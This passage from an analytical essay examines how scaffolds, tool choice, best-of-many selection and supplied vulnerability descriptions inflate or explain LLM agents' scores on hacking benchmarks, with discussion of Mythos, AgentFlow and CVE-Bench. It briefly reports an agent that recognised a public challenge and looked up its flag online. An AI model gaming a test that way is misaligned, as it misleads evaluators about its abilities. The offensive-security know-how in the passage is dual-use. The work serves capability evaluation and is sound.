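Any one scaffold has a chance of about 11.5% of solving at least 16 tasks, for a score of 40% or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.885²⁰, or about 91%. Doing the same for every possible number of tasks, and adding up the results, gives the expected best score:

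E(best) = Σ [1 − F(k − 1)²⁰], for k from 1 to 40

Here F(k − 1) is the chance that a single scaffold solves fewer than k tasks. The sum comes to about 17.6 tasks, or 44%. A quicker method is to treat the scores as a bell curve. The best of 20 draws is then on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 43.5%. So the team can expect to report 43 or 44% for a scaffold whose true rate is 30%, even though nobody has cheated and no scaffold is better than the rest. With 400 tasks instead of 40, the expected best score would be about 34%.

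Real scaffolds don't have independent scores, though. Scaffolds that share a model and a set of tasks tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones. In the extreme case, every scaffold solves the same 12 tasks and no others, so all 20 score 30% and picking the best changes nothing. In a less extreme case, every scaffold solves the same 8 tasks, none can solve another 24, and each has an even chance on each of the remaining 8. The average is still 12 tasks, but the scores can differ only on those last 8, so the expected best score falls from 44% to about 36%.

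Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this kind of similarity among 66 programs that classify images. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. This may help explain why researchers reused popular image tests for almost a decade with little sign of overfitting.

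This is only limited reassurance about hacking tests, because the main image test had 50,000 images. Even if the programs' mistakes were independent of one another, researchers could have scored more than 250,000 programs on it and still been 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of its true value. On a test with 40 tasks, a single score can easily be off by 14 percentage points.

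The calculation also assumes that the team designed all 20 scaffolds in advance. If so, as Mania and colleagues explain, the error in the scores is on the order of √(log k / n) for k configurations and n test items. But if the team designs each new scaffold after seeing how the previous ones scored, the worst case rises to about √(k / n), which grows much faster as k increases. Choosing the best scaffold is then hard to distinguish from fitting a scaffold to the test items.

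Testing on held-out tasks reveals the inflation, whichever of the two causes produced it. If the team runs its 44% scaffold once on 40 new tasks, its expected score falls back to 30%. One small rerun can still mislead, since the scaffold has about a one in nine chance of scoring 40% or more again. If the team tries all 20 scaffolds on the new tasks and reports the best score, it repeats the original mistake.

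Even when tuning inflates a score, part of the gain can be real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a prompt search that compared candidates on only 24 tasks. On 500 held-out tasks, which shared no topics with the original 24, the winning prompt raised the agent's score from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was larger on the original tasks, and the paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample.

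*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports evidence of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions added about 100 points to the best rating. Experiments on the site showed that submitting several versions can give an advantage even when the underlying models are identical.

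### When the attacker is an engineer too

Defenders of engineered tests can reply that all software reflects its makers' skill. The model does too, since engineers trained it and other people wrote much of the text it learned from. Real attackers can also be good engineers, and their engineering adds to the danger, as the model does.

Riegler and colleagues accept much of this. They concede that their scaffold took months of work and skills that most attackers lack. But they say that state-aligned groups and organised criminals aren't held back by a lack of skill, and that anyone can use a scaffold once it is published. They go on to argue that whoever assembles such a system should have to assess it.

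This reply doesn't resolve the problem of selection, because the extra 14 points in the example don't reflect anyone's skill. An attacker who copies the winning scaffold would succeed 30% of the time. An attacker could instead run all 20 scaffolds against every target and need only one to work, but the reported 44% wouldn't measure that either. If the scaffolds' results were independent, at least one would succeed against a new target 99.9% of the time. If the targets were like the tasks in the less extreme case, the figure would be about 40%. Evaluators worried about such an attacker should measure how often at least one of the 20 succeeds.

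The objection that the scaffold was fitted to the test also mostly holds. Some tuning to the target is realistic, because a patient attacker can watch an agent fail against a company and then revise the scaffold. But Riegler and colleagues had a list of the nine flaws, so they could see that the agent had missed the integer overflow and write a search for it. An attacker facing an unfamiliar program doesn't know which flaws the agent has missed. A score that depends on such a list therefore overstates what even a very skilled attacker could expect on a new target.

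The substitution objection applies only to claims about the model. Anyone with the finished pipeline could find the nine flaws in that program on a laptop. But an attacker who already had the fuzzer, the handmade inputs and the text patterns would have gained almost nothing by adding the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

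## The argument that a score belongs to the model and scaffold together

A third view holds that a model's hacking ability can't be measured apart from a scaffold, even in principle, because every test needs some way to show the model its target and carry out its commands. Defenders of elicitation, who credit the model with a success, and sceptics, who credit the engineers, both assume that the model could be measured by itself. On the third view, whether a model can break into a network depends on which scaffold it runs in, so researchers should report results for a named combination of the two.

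### Every test supplies an interface

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a scaffold as three procedures, which choose what the model sees at each turn, carry out its actions, and decide when the run ends. It defines an agent as the pair (m, h) of model m and scaffold h, and attributes the score to the pair. Every test needs all three procedures. Even a plain agent's scaffold has to show the model some part of the conversation and stop after some number of turns, and its designers could have made both choices differently.

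Scaffold choices that look trivial can change a score substantially. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu and Shen (2026) took a model trained on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks, and reversed the order in which the scaffold listed the parts of each observation. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the best action at every step stayed the same. An evaluator who used the reversed order would have reported a weak model.

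Someone who believes in latent capability can reply that the higher score measures the model's ability. This is convincing when the set-ups differ only in something minor, such as the order of a list. It is less convincing when the set-ups add tools, because people disagree about which tools are fair. Two models may also do best in different scaffolds, in which case comparing their "own" abilities still means comparing two combinations of model and scaffold.

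### One model in many scaffolds

In *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) built AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds, and tested it on 89 tasks from the second version of Terminal-Bench. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and automatic checks (Merrill and colleagues, 2026, *Terminal-Bench*). The tasks cover difficult command-line work in general, so their results are only indirect evidence about hacking.

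Liu and colleagues, quoted in the research digest *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), write that design choices move the success rate from 20% to 80% while the model stays fixed. Riegler and colleagues describe this as the range across publicly ranked scaffolds. That description is hard to reconcile with Wizwand's table *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, in which ten other scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.6 score between 60.9% and 81.4%. Aktagon's summary of the paper (2026), published under the paper's own title, attributes the wider range to three systems using that model. If so, the weakest of the three was not among the ten in the table. The spread among those ten is still large, at about 20 points, but it is only about a third of the 60-point range that Liu and colleagues report.

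AgentFlow represents each scaffold as a short program that lists the agents, their prompts and tools, the messages they pass to each other and the rules for retrying. A language model proposes a change to this program. An automatic check rejects about a fifth of the proposals because they could not work, for example when one agent's prompt refers to information that no other agent supplies. AgentFlow runs the rest on the tasks and records the test results, the programs' output, which lines of code ran and which memory errors occurred. The language model uses these records to diagnose which part of the scaffold failed and to propose the next change. A single change can add an agent, redirect messages and rewrite a prompt.

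According to the *Daily Scholar Papers Report*, the search raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.2% to 84.3%, but it started from a poor scaffold. Terminus 2, the scaffold that Terminal-Bench's team wrote, scores 65.6% with the same model in Wizwand's table. The search's first five steps, which fixed tools and coordination, added 28.8 points, which only brought the agent to about the level of Terminus 2. Specialist agents and better retry rules then added 15.8 points, and running several agents in parallel and merging their work added 4.5. These later gains, about 20 points in all, better measure what an elaborate scaffold adds to a competent one. *HarnessFlow* (2026), a later search method, gained an average of 10.89 points over a basic scaffold across six benchmarks.

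Even 20 points may be too high. AgentFlow scored each candidate by its average success on the benchmark's tasks, and if the final 84.3% comes from those same tasks, some of it probably reflects fitting to them and selection. Its lead over the best hand-built scaffold was 2.9 points, or fewer than three tasks. *MetaVul* (2026), which searches for scaffolds that detect vulnerable code, has a better design because it tests the surviving scaffolds on held-out code, both with the model used in the search and with others.

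AgentFlow's ablations show how hard it is to divide the credit. When the researchers stopped the search from changing prompts, the final score was 32.5 points lower. Stopping it from changing tools lowered the score by 12.4 points, and stopping it from changing the arrangement of agents lowered it by 7.9. These losses total 52.8 points, more than the 49.1 gained by the whole search. The changes depended on one another (a new specialist agent is little use without a good prompt), so nobody can assign each a fixed share. The line between model and scaffold is also blurred, because Claude Opus 4.6 both proposed the changes and ran inside the scaffold. The gain therefore partly reflects the model's own engineering, which makes it a poor measure of human skill.

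Liu and colleagues also ran the search on Google's Chrome browser with Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. This time, the search favoured scaffolds that produced more distinct crashes. It found ten previously unknown flaws, two of them critical, and Google confirmed them all. Riegler and colleagues note that this took seven days on a cluster of 192 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. Because the flaws were unknown, nobody could have fitted the scaffold to a list of answers, so the Chrome result is better evidence than the benchmark score of what the model and scaffold can do together. For scale, SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports that Google, which has its own scaffold for searching Chrome's code, had patched more than 1,800 bugs in the browser in 2026 by July. Measuring how much the AgentFlow scaffold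 contributed to the ten finds would require running Kimi K2.5 in a simple loop with the same week of computing.

### Five scaffolds on 33 hacking tasks

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) compare five scaffolds on hacking tasks. They ran the same model, alias2-mini, in each scaffold on 33 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, with the same time limits. They then combined all the scaffolds except Mistral Vibe. In one version, the four agents worked on each task at the same time and wrote their findings to a shared folder.

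| Set-up, all with alias2-mini | Tasks solved (of 33) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI, a small scaffold revised by a language model | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Four scaffolds run separately, counting any success | 17 | $8,841 |
| Four scaffolds in parallel, without sharing | 17 | $7,322 |
| Four scaffolds in parallel, sharing findings | 19 | $5,480 |

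The scaffold clearly mattered for this model, since the best two scaffolds solved twice as many tasks as the worst. Some of that gap comes from different budgets. CAI stopped after 100 turns and issued 386 commands over the whole test, compared with 8,370 for Claude Code. But the scaffolds also differed in which tasks they solved, and GCAI solved two on which both Claude Code and Codex ran out of time.

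Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best scaffold is a combination of different ones, but their evidence is thin. Four scaffolds that shared findings solved two more tasks than the same four without sharing, and four more than the best single scaffold. If the sharing version solved everything Claude Code did plus four more, and each of those four differences were a coin toss, all four would still favor the same side one time in eight. The combined versions also had four agents trying each task. The paper compares the cost of sharing with that of Claude Code, but Codex solved just as many tasks as Claude Code for a third of the money, so the fair comparison is probably with three runs of Codex.

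Seven of the eight authors work at Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini and CAI. The company's existing scaffold, CAI, came last, but the paper also introduces the company's new system for combining scaffolds. The researchers deliberately chose a model of middling ability, because a frontier model would have solved most of the easier tasks and left less room for scaffolds to differ. That is sensible for studying scaffolds, but the differences would probably be smaller with the strongest models.

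### Separating the model, the scaffold and the fit between them

Researchers who run several models in several scaffolds can split each score into parts, as *MedicalHarness* does:

score(m, h) = average + model effect + scaffold effect + fit(m, h) + run-to-run variation

The fit is how much better or worse a model performs in a particular scaffold than one would expect from the model and scaffold separately. If the fit is small, the better model is better in every scaffold, and people can discuss models alone with little error. The system view, that a score belongs to the model and scaffold together, therefore depends on the fit being large.

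The evidence is mixed. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) accounts better for chance because it repeats its runs. It tests seven models in three scaffolds. On 45 hard tasks, each scaffold came first with at least one model, but averaged over the models, no two scaffolds differed. The split in first places is weak evidence that particular models suit particular scaffolds, because if the scaffolds were equally good and the winner for each model were random, there would still be an 83% chance of each scaffold winning at least once.

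*What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. In other comparisons it cites, scores varied by 23.8 and 27.4 points across scaffolds. These ranges depend heavily on which scaffolds and models the researchers include, since one broken scaffold can widen the range as much as one very weak model. Token use can differ far more than scores. In another of the paper's examples, the same model scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

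A combined score can also rise while the agent becomes less useful to an attacker who can retry many times. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks. Its pass@1 is 50%, but with ten independent attempts at each task it will almost certainly solve them all. A revised scaffold that always solves seven of the tasks and never the other three has a pass@1 of 70%, and more attempts add nothing. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tests for this pattern and finds at least one case in which an optimised scaffold raised pass@1 but left the agent less able to solve the harder problems.

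Researchers can report one score for the model and scaffold together and still study what each contributed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) runs five models in four scaffolds and separates the steps a model took on its own initiative from those a prompt asked for and those the scaffold performed. For the encrypted note, this separation would distinguish the plain agent from the one with the purpose-built tool.

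### Who should assess the combination

Riegler and colleagues argue that if capability belongs to the whole system, the model's developer cannot be the only party with a legal duty to assess it. They say the duty should fall on whoever shapes the system and can foresee what it will do. In their planted-flaw experiment, that was the team that built the scaffold.

They find the same principle in existing EU law. Under the AI Act, as they read it, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of its whole product, including components made by others. But the AI Act's main roles are provider, deployer, distributor and importer, and none of them clearly fits someone who builds a scaffold around an existing model. Under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies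 a general-purpose model counts as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and writing a scaffold involves no training.

Riegler and colleagues doubt the objection that the law already covers evaluators as providers. Anyone who puts an AI system into service counts as a provider, but evaluators often use a scaffold only internally, so a provider's duty may never apply. The rule on modification applies only to a high-risk system already on the market, and it is unclear whether a downloadable model counts as one. They accept that a regulator might stretch the rules to fit, but say nobody designed them for this purpose.

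They answer the objection that criminals would ignore such a duty by saying that it is meant for people who publish or rely on capability figures, and that restrictions on models remain necessary for everyone else. They also concede that restricting a model gives defenders time, but they think it gives less than policymakers suppose. AISI published its results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026. On 30 April it reported similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks to Mythos's 68.6% and completed a 32-step simulated network attack in two of ten attempts to Mythos's three. The short gap between these results is fair evidence about restrictions, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case, because it counts only if AISI's scores reflect something about the two models and not just AISI's scaffold.

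The proposed duty is modest for evaluators, because they assembled the scaffold and are well placed to say what it contributed. It would be much harder to apply to everyone who builds agents. One person may publish a scaffold, another may add a tool to it, and a third may connect it to a newer model, so none of them controls the whole agent. Twenty public scaffolds and ten models make 200 combinations, and each new model adds 20 more.

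### Decisions about a single model

The system view prevents the common mistake of quoting a pipeline's score as if it were the model's. But developers release models, and governments restrict them, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Officials still have to make decisions about a model even when its score describes only one combination of model and scaffold.

When scores depend on the scaffold, the usual way to compare models is to run them all in the same one. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* runs every model in Terminus 2, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra 87.27%. The order might be different in another scaffold. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code 83.1%, but in Terminus 2 Claude Fable 5 leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. Each of these scores has an uncertainty of about two points,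 so both leads could be due to chance.

A shared scaffold may also favour models trained with a similar one. Mu and Shen divide a scaffold's effect into a ceiling, the best result any model could achieve with it, and a mismatch, the amount by which a given model falls short of that ceiling. Further training can reduce the mismatch but doesn't change the ceiling. In their web tasks, the existing model did worse with some new scaffolds than with the old one, even though the new ones had higher ceilings. After further training in those scaffolds, the model outperformed the original agent in every such case. An evaluator who discards a scaffold because a current model performs poorly with it may therefore underestimate a later model trained to use it.

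A combined score is also a poor guide to how the next model will score in the same scaffold. If the fit between model and scaffold were negligible, switching scaffolds would change each model's score by about the same amount. In Wizwand's table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 4.7 points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. Applying that difference to Claude Fable 5's 80.4% in Terminus 2 predicts 75.7% in Claude Code. Its actual score in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard was 83.1%, more than seven points above the prediction and higher than its score in Terminus 2.

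Part of that error may come from changes to the benchmark between versions 2 and 2.1, or to Claude Code itself. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that popular scaffolds release more than two updates a day, so even "Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code" can refer to more than one combination. To avoid this problem, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a single version of Claude Code in their tests.

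Some scaffolds also help models other than the one they were developed with. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, searched for a scaffold automatically, froze the result and ran it with models from three other families. Each gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2. In their ablations, the original gain came from tools, memory and the code between the model and its tools, with little from the main prompt, whereas AgentFlow's score fell most when its search could not change prompts. AgentFlow's prompts also determine what information each agent receives, which may explain some of the difference. A developer could reasonably expect a new model to benefit from a scaffold like Lin and colleagues', but would still have to test the model in it to learn how much, because the gain varied by a factor of two between families.

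## How much a supplied vulnerability description contributes

A vulnerability description is one of the easiest kinds of help to remove, because it is usually a single paragraph of the prompt. In the best-known ablation of this kind, from April 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws tested with the description and 7% without it. The difference is hard to interpret because removing the paragraph changed more than one thing.

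### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 flaws in open-source software. Fourteen came from the CVE list and one from an academic paper on attacks that exploit the timing of database requests. The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable system in isolation, dropped any flaw they could not reproduce, and checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

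Fang and colleagues' agent was GPT-4 in a ReAct loop with a browser, a command line, a code interpreter, file editing and web search. The scaffold appears minimal, with 91 lines of code including logging, but the prompt was 1,056 tokens long. They describe the prompt as detailed and say it encouraged the agent to be creative and keep trying different approaches. OpenAI asked them not to publish it, so they offer it only on request, and most readers can't check whether it also contains advice suited to these particular flaws.

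With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts, but only 40% of single runs succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Two standard vulnerability scanners also found none, although they could not run on several of the targets. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, so memorised answers probably don't explain its result.

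Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases and exploited only one of them. Fang and colleagues conclude that their agent is much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

If the description only named the flaw, GPT-4 should have done nearly as well on the five flaws it identified by itself. At its 87% rate, it would be expected to exploit about four of them. However, it identified these flaws in at least one of five attempts, not necessarily in all five. If it identified each flaw only once, it had one chance to exploit each, and at the 40% rate the expected number of successes is two. It would then exploit one or none about a third of the time. The figures are therefore not enough to show whether the description also helped with the attack itself.

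Some of the drop may also come from the scaffold. Without a description, the agent typically chose one type of attack, tried variations on it and never went back to try another type. It took an average of 21 actions, compared with 24 when it had the description. Fang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's limited context length was part of the reason, and they suggest adding a planner and subagents. Their simple loop suited an agent that already knew what to attack but was poorly suited to exploring, so the 7% may understate what GPT-4 could find.

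### Public exploits and the search tool

Later that month, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a critique that focused on the agent's web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and all were linked from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Rohlf thinks GPT-4 was probably finding existing attacks and adapting them. He considers this useful automation, but not evidence that GPT-4 can work out an exploit itself.

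Rohlf also suspected that the researchers had made the test easier by how they chose vulnerabilities. They kept only those they could reproduce, and a vulnerability is much easier to reproduce when somebody has already published an attack. He tried one case, giving GPT-4 only the description, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include. His test was informal, and he doesn't mention giving GPT-4 a running target where it might have found the missing detail.

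By Rohlf's own count, published exploits can't explain every success. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and he found exploits for 11, so at least two of its successes were on flaws with no exploit that he found. The true number is probably three or four, because one of GPT-4's two failures was on a flaw whose public advisory, he says, contained an exploit. Looking things up was also not enough by itself, since GPT-3.5 failed on every flaw in the same framework. Fang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 was much worse at using tools.

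Rohlf's remarks on the two failures suggest that 87% may even be too low. Fang and colleagues thought a detailed description in Chinese had confused their agent in one case, but GPT-4 explained the text correctly when Rohlf asked it directly. In the other case, the agent could not navigate a website, a problem Rohlf thought a better browser tool would fix. Both failures might count as spurious under METR's rules.

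An agent without the description also doesn't know what to search for, so the ablation can't settle the dispute. Separating the two effects would require at least two more runs.

| Description | Web search | Flaws exploited within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 13 of 15 |
| No | Yes | 1 of 15 |
| Yes | No | No result |
| No | No | No result |

The third row matters most. If GPT-4 still exploited about 13 flaws with the description but no search, Rohlf's explanation would be wrong. If it exploited only one or two, most of its successes with search would have depended on the published attacks. The transcripts would also help by showing which pages the agent opened, but Fang and colleagues did not release them. Agents sometimes look up answers. ProjectDiscovery's *Oh My Rogue Agent* describes a model that recognised a public hacking challenge, searched for its name and found the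 flag in the original source code.

Fang and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Rohlf. One of them, Daniel Kang, told The Register in an email quoted by Slashdot that GPT-4 "can actually autonomously carry out the steps to perform certain exploits". His statement is compatible with Rohlf's account, because an agent that follows a published exploit also carries out its steps.

### Expert agents without a description

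The same group's next study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), addressed both the weak scaffold and the search tool. The researchers built a team of agents in which a planner explores a website and decides what to attack, and a manager then passes the work to six experts. Four of the experts each specialise in one common type of web flaw, one runs a vulnerability scanner and one is a generalist. The researchers made sure by hand that the agents didn't search for the flaws online.

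*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* tested a team of GPT-4 agents on 14 web flaws, all made public after GPT-4's training data ended. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single runs. Early coverage, such as New Atlas' *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate*, reports a higher figure from the paper's first version, which used 15 flaws.

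For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran the earlier single agent on the same flaws. Based on the ratios they report, it exploited about 21% of them without the description and about 76% with it. A better scaffold therefore closed more than a third of that gap without a description or published exploit. Evaluators who had tested only the single agent would have attributed all 55 percentage points to the description, although a planner could supply some of them. Zhu and colleagues did not report a run of the team with the description, so how much it would add to the team's results is unknown.

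This is the closest the group came to answering Rohlf. It shows that GPT-4 could exploit some real flaws without looking up an attack, but it doesn't fill in the third row of the table. Zhu and colleagues mention the ban on searching when they describe the team's experts, but it is unclear whether the ban also applied to the single agent that had the description.

The researchers also helped the team in other ways. They collected five or six documents from the web for each expert, and they adapted the prompts to each flaw by adding necessary details such as a user account. An account is part of the test setup and reveals little about the flaw. Each expert's documents are more like a textbook chapter on one type of attack. The choice of experts also narrows the search, since nine of the 14 flaws belong to three types that had their own specialist. But these are among the most common types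 of web flaw, so a tester who had never seen the 14 would probably have chosen them too.

Zhu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Without the documents, the single-run success rate fell by more than half, while the rate over five attempts fell by 20%, or about one vulnerability in this small set. The documents seem mainly to have made the agents more reliable at attacks they could already complete with enough tries. Replacing the specialists with a single generic agent halved the rate over five attempts.

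Removing the planner and manager and calling the experts at random caused the largest drop, cutting the success rate over five attempts to about 7%, a sixth of its original value. This exaggerates the planner's contribution, because calling experts at random did worse than using a single agent with no team, which scored about 21%. The single agent is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that the whole team only doubled the score.

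### When an agent does better without the description

*CVE-Bench*, from the same group, compares the two settings on its 40 flaws, all rated critical and made public within six weeks in 2024. It ran three agents on GPT-4o, with five attempts each. The best results were 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. However, the paper's introduction attributes the 13% to the one-day setting, and the highest figure that *CyberEvolver* takes from the paper is 12.5%.

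The description only doubled the best score here, compared with a 13-fold increase in the first study. This is probably mainly because of how *CVE-Bench* scores attacks. Its grader accepts any of eight kinds of damage, such as stealing data or logging in as the administrator, and the agent can cause them through any flaw in the application. An agent without the description can therefore look for an easier flaw than the one on the CVE list.

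AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, scored higher without descriptions than with them. In one application, the CVE description concerned a payroll page, but AutoGPT got in as administrator through a simpler flaw in the login form. Attackers try the login form first, and a description that points elsewhere can waste the agent's limited turns. Similarly, in one of Zhu and colleagues' case studies, an expert exploited a real flaw on a different page from the one on the CVE list.

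It makes sense to count these successes, because an attacker who just wants to get in can use any flaw. But counting them makes the difference between the two *CVE-Bench* scores a poor measure of how much a description helps an agent exploit the flaw it describes. To measure that, the grader would have to check in both settings whether the agent used that particular flaw.

Even without the description, an agent can get help finding the flaw from its tools. One of the three agents was the team from the previous study, which the researchers improved by giving its database specialist sqlmap, a public tool that tests websites for one common type of database flaw. Without descriptions, 68% of the team's successes involved gaining access to databases, compared with none of AutoGPT's. In one run, sqlmap located the weak point. The planner then told the specialist to write an attack without the tool.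 All 12 attempts failed, so the team went back to sqlmap, which extracted the data. The agents deserve some credit for choosing the tool and continuing after it worked, but human-written code found and exploited the flaw.

It is also hard to tell why the success rate with a description fell from 87% in the first study to 25% in *CVE-Bench*. The flaws were different and perhaps harder, but *CVE-Bench* also stopped each agent after 30 iterations. In the first study, five of the 15 flaws took GPT-4 more than 30 actions on average.

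*ZeroDayBench* addresses the problem of published answers by using 22 new critical flaws that agents must find and patch. It reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet do this autonomously. These models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

### One function from an operating system

Evaluators can also reveal a flaw's location without describing the flaw, by showing the model only the code that contains it. This practice became central to a dispute in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and limited access to the model for that reason. Anthropic's examples included a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

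Within two days, AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws, had published and updated a test of much smaller models on the same two examples. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the function containing each flaw, with some context, and asked them to assess it. Each got one question and no tools. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. One recovered the OpenBSD flaw in full. Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model.

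AISLE gave the models a large hint by supplying the function, which has about 58 of the roughly 7.5 million lines of code in FreeBSD's core, or about one line in 130,000. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester, the OpenBSD prompt went further and told the models to consider what happens when certain numbers grow so large that they wrap around, which is central to that flaw. Fort acknowledges that such hints make the scores an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow down the code in the same way.

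Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured the effect of narrowing the code by giving five larger models either the whole file or only the function, with eight runs per model for each. On the FreeBSD flaw, three frontier models made the right function their main finding and explained part of the mechanism in 2 of 24 runs with the whole file and 16 of 24 with only the function. On the OpenBSD flaw, most models missed one of the three parts of the explanation even when they saw only the function. The missing part was apparently the wrap-around, which AISLE's prompt had told its models to consider.

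But the model can narrow down the code itself. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the researchers supplied the file and had the model divide it into pieces. A separate agent running the same model then examined each piece. All the tests included the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, and two of the tests used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
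|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, small models | The function, with context and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, Claude Opus 4.6 | The function | Right function and part of the mechanism in 8 of 8 runs | Full explanation in 1 of 8 runs |
| Semgrep, Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole file | Main finding in 0 of 8 runs | Main finding in 0 of 8 runs |
| Vidoc Security, Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole file, which the model divided up | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |

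The last two rows suggest that a general workflow can replace much of what AISLE did by hand. Dividing a file into pieces requires no knowledge of the flaw and would help with almost any long file, so it counts as elicitation. The comparison is rough, because the two companies graded answers differently and Vidoc ran each case only three times. Vidoc's other results were mixed. GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and neither model fully recovered the flaws in two other programs. Vidoc also chose the file, so the models did not have to search the rest of the operating system.

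A model that calls most functions flawed is also more likely to pass a test on one function known to be flawed, because the test doesn't measure false alarms. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE reran most of the models on a repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and they still reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs. Repaired code looks almost the same as the flawed version, so the rate on ordinary code is probably lower. But FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files, and if a model wrongly flagged even one in 20, somebody would have to check 1,750 false alarms.

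AISLE's second test was closer to a real search. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model examine each file separately and then review its own findings several times. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired version, they correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs. Fort wrote the scanner's prompts after Anthropic had published the flaw and aimed them at the broad class of memory errors it belongs to, so the prompts gave the models some help.

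He then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD core with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that series. It produced hundreds of findings, and AISLE checked the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores using coding assistants and human review. Several were real bugs, according to Fort, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. These finds are better evidence than the repeated tests on Anthropic's example because nobody knew the answers when the scan began, but they show what a small model achieved together with the scanner, the stronger assistants and the human reviewers. Fort does not claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

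Anthropic's own search also narrowed the code. Fort quotes the company's explanation that Claude first ranks each file by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then starts with the most promising ones. The prompt, as the penetration tester quotes it, was essentially a request to find a security vulnerability in the program. By this account, the model chose where to look, and people supplied only a general procedure.

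Anthropic's figures on false alarms are incomplete, and *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cited this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's published examples were representative. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects by late May 2026. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. That rate may not apply to the other 21,119 unless the firms reviewed a random sample.

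All four companies sell products that benefit from their conclusions, but AISLE's and Semgrep's results are fairly consistent with each other. Small models can often recognise a straightforward flaw when shown where it is, while larger models often miss the same flaw in a whole file unless the scaffold divides the file up. These results don't show that the small models could match Mythos at building attacks. Fort asked his models only to reason about an attack on FreeBSD, and Vidoc did not attempt one.

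### Exploiting known flaws and finding new ones

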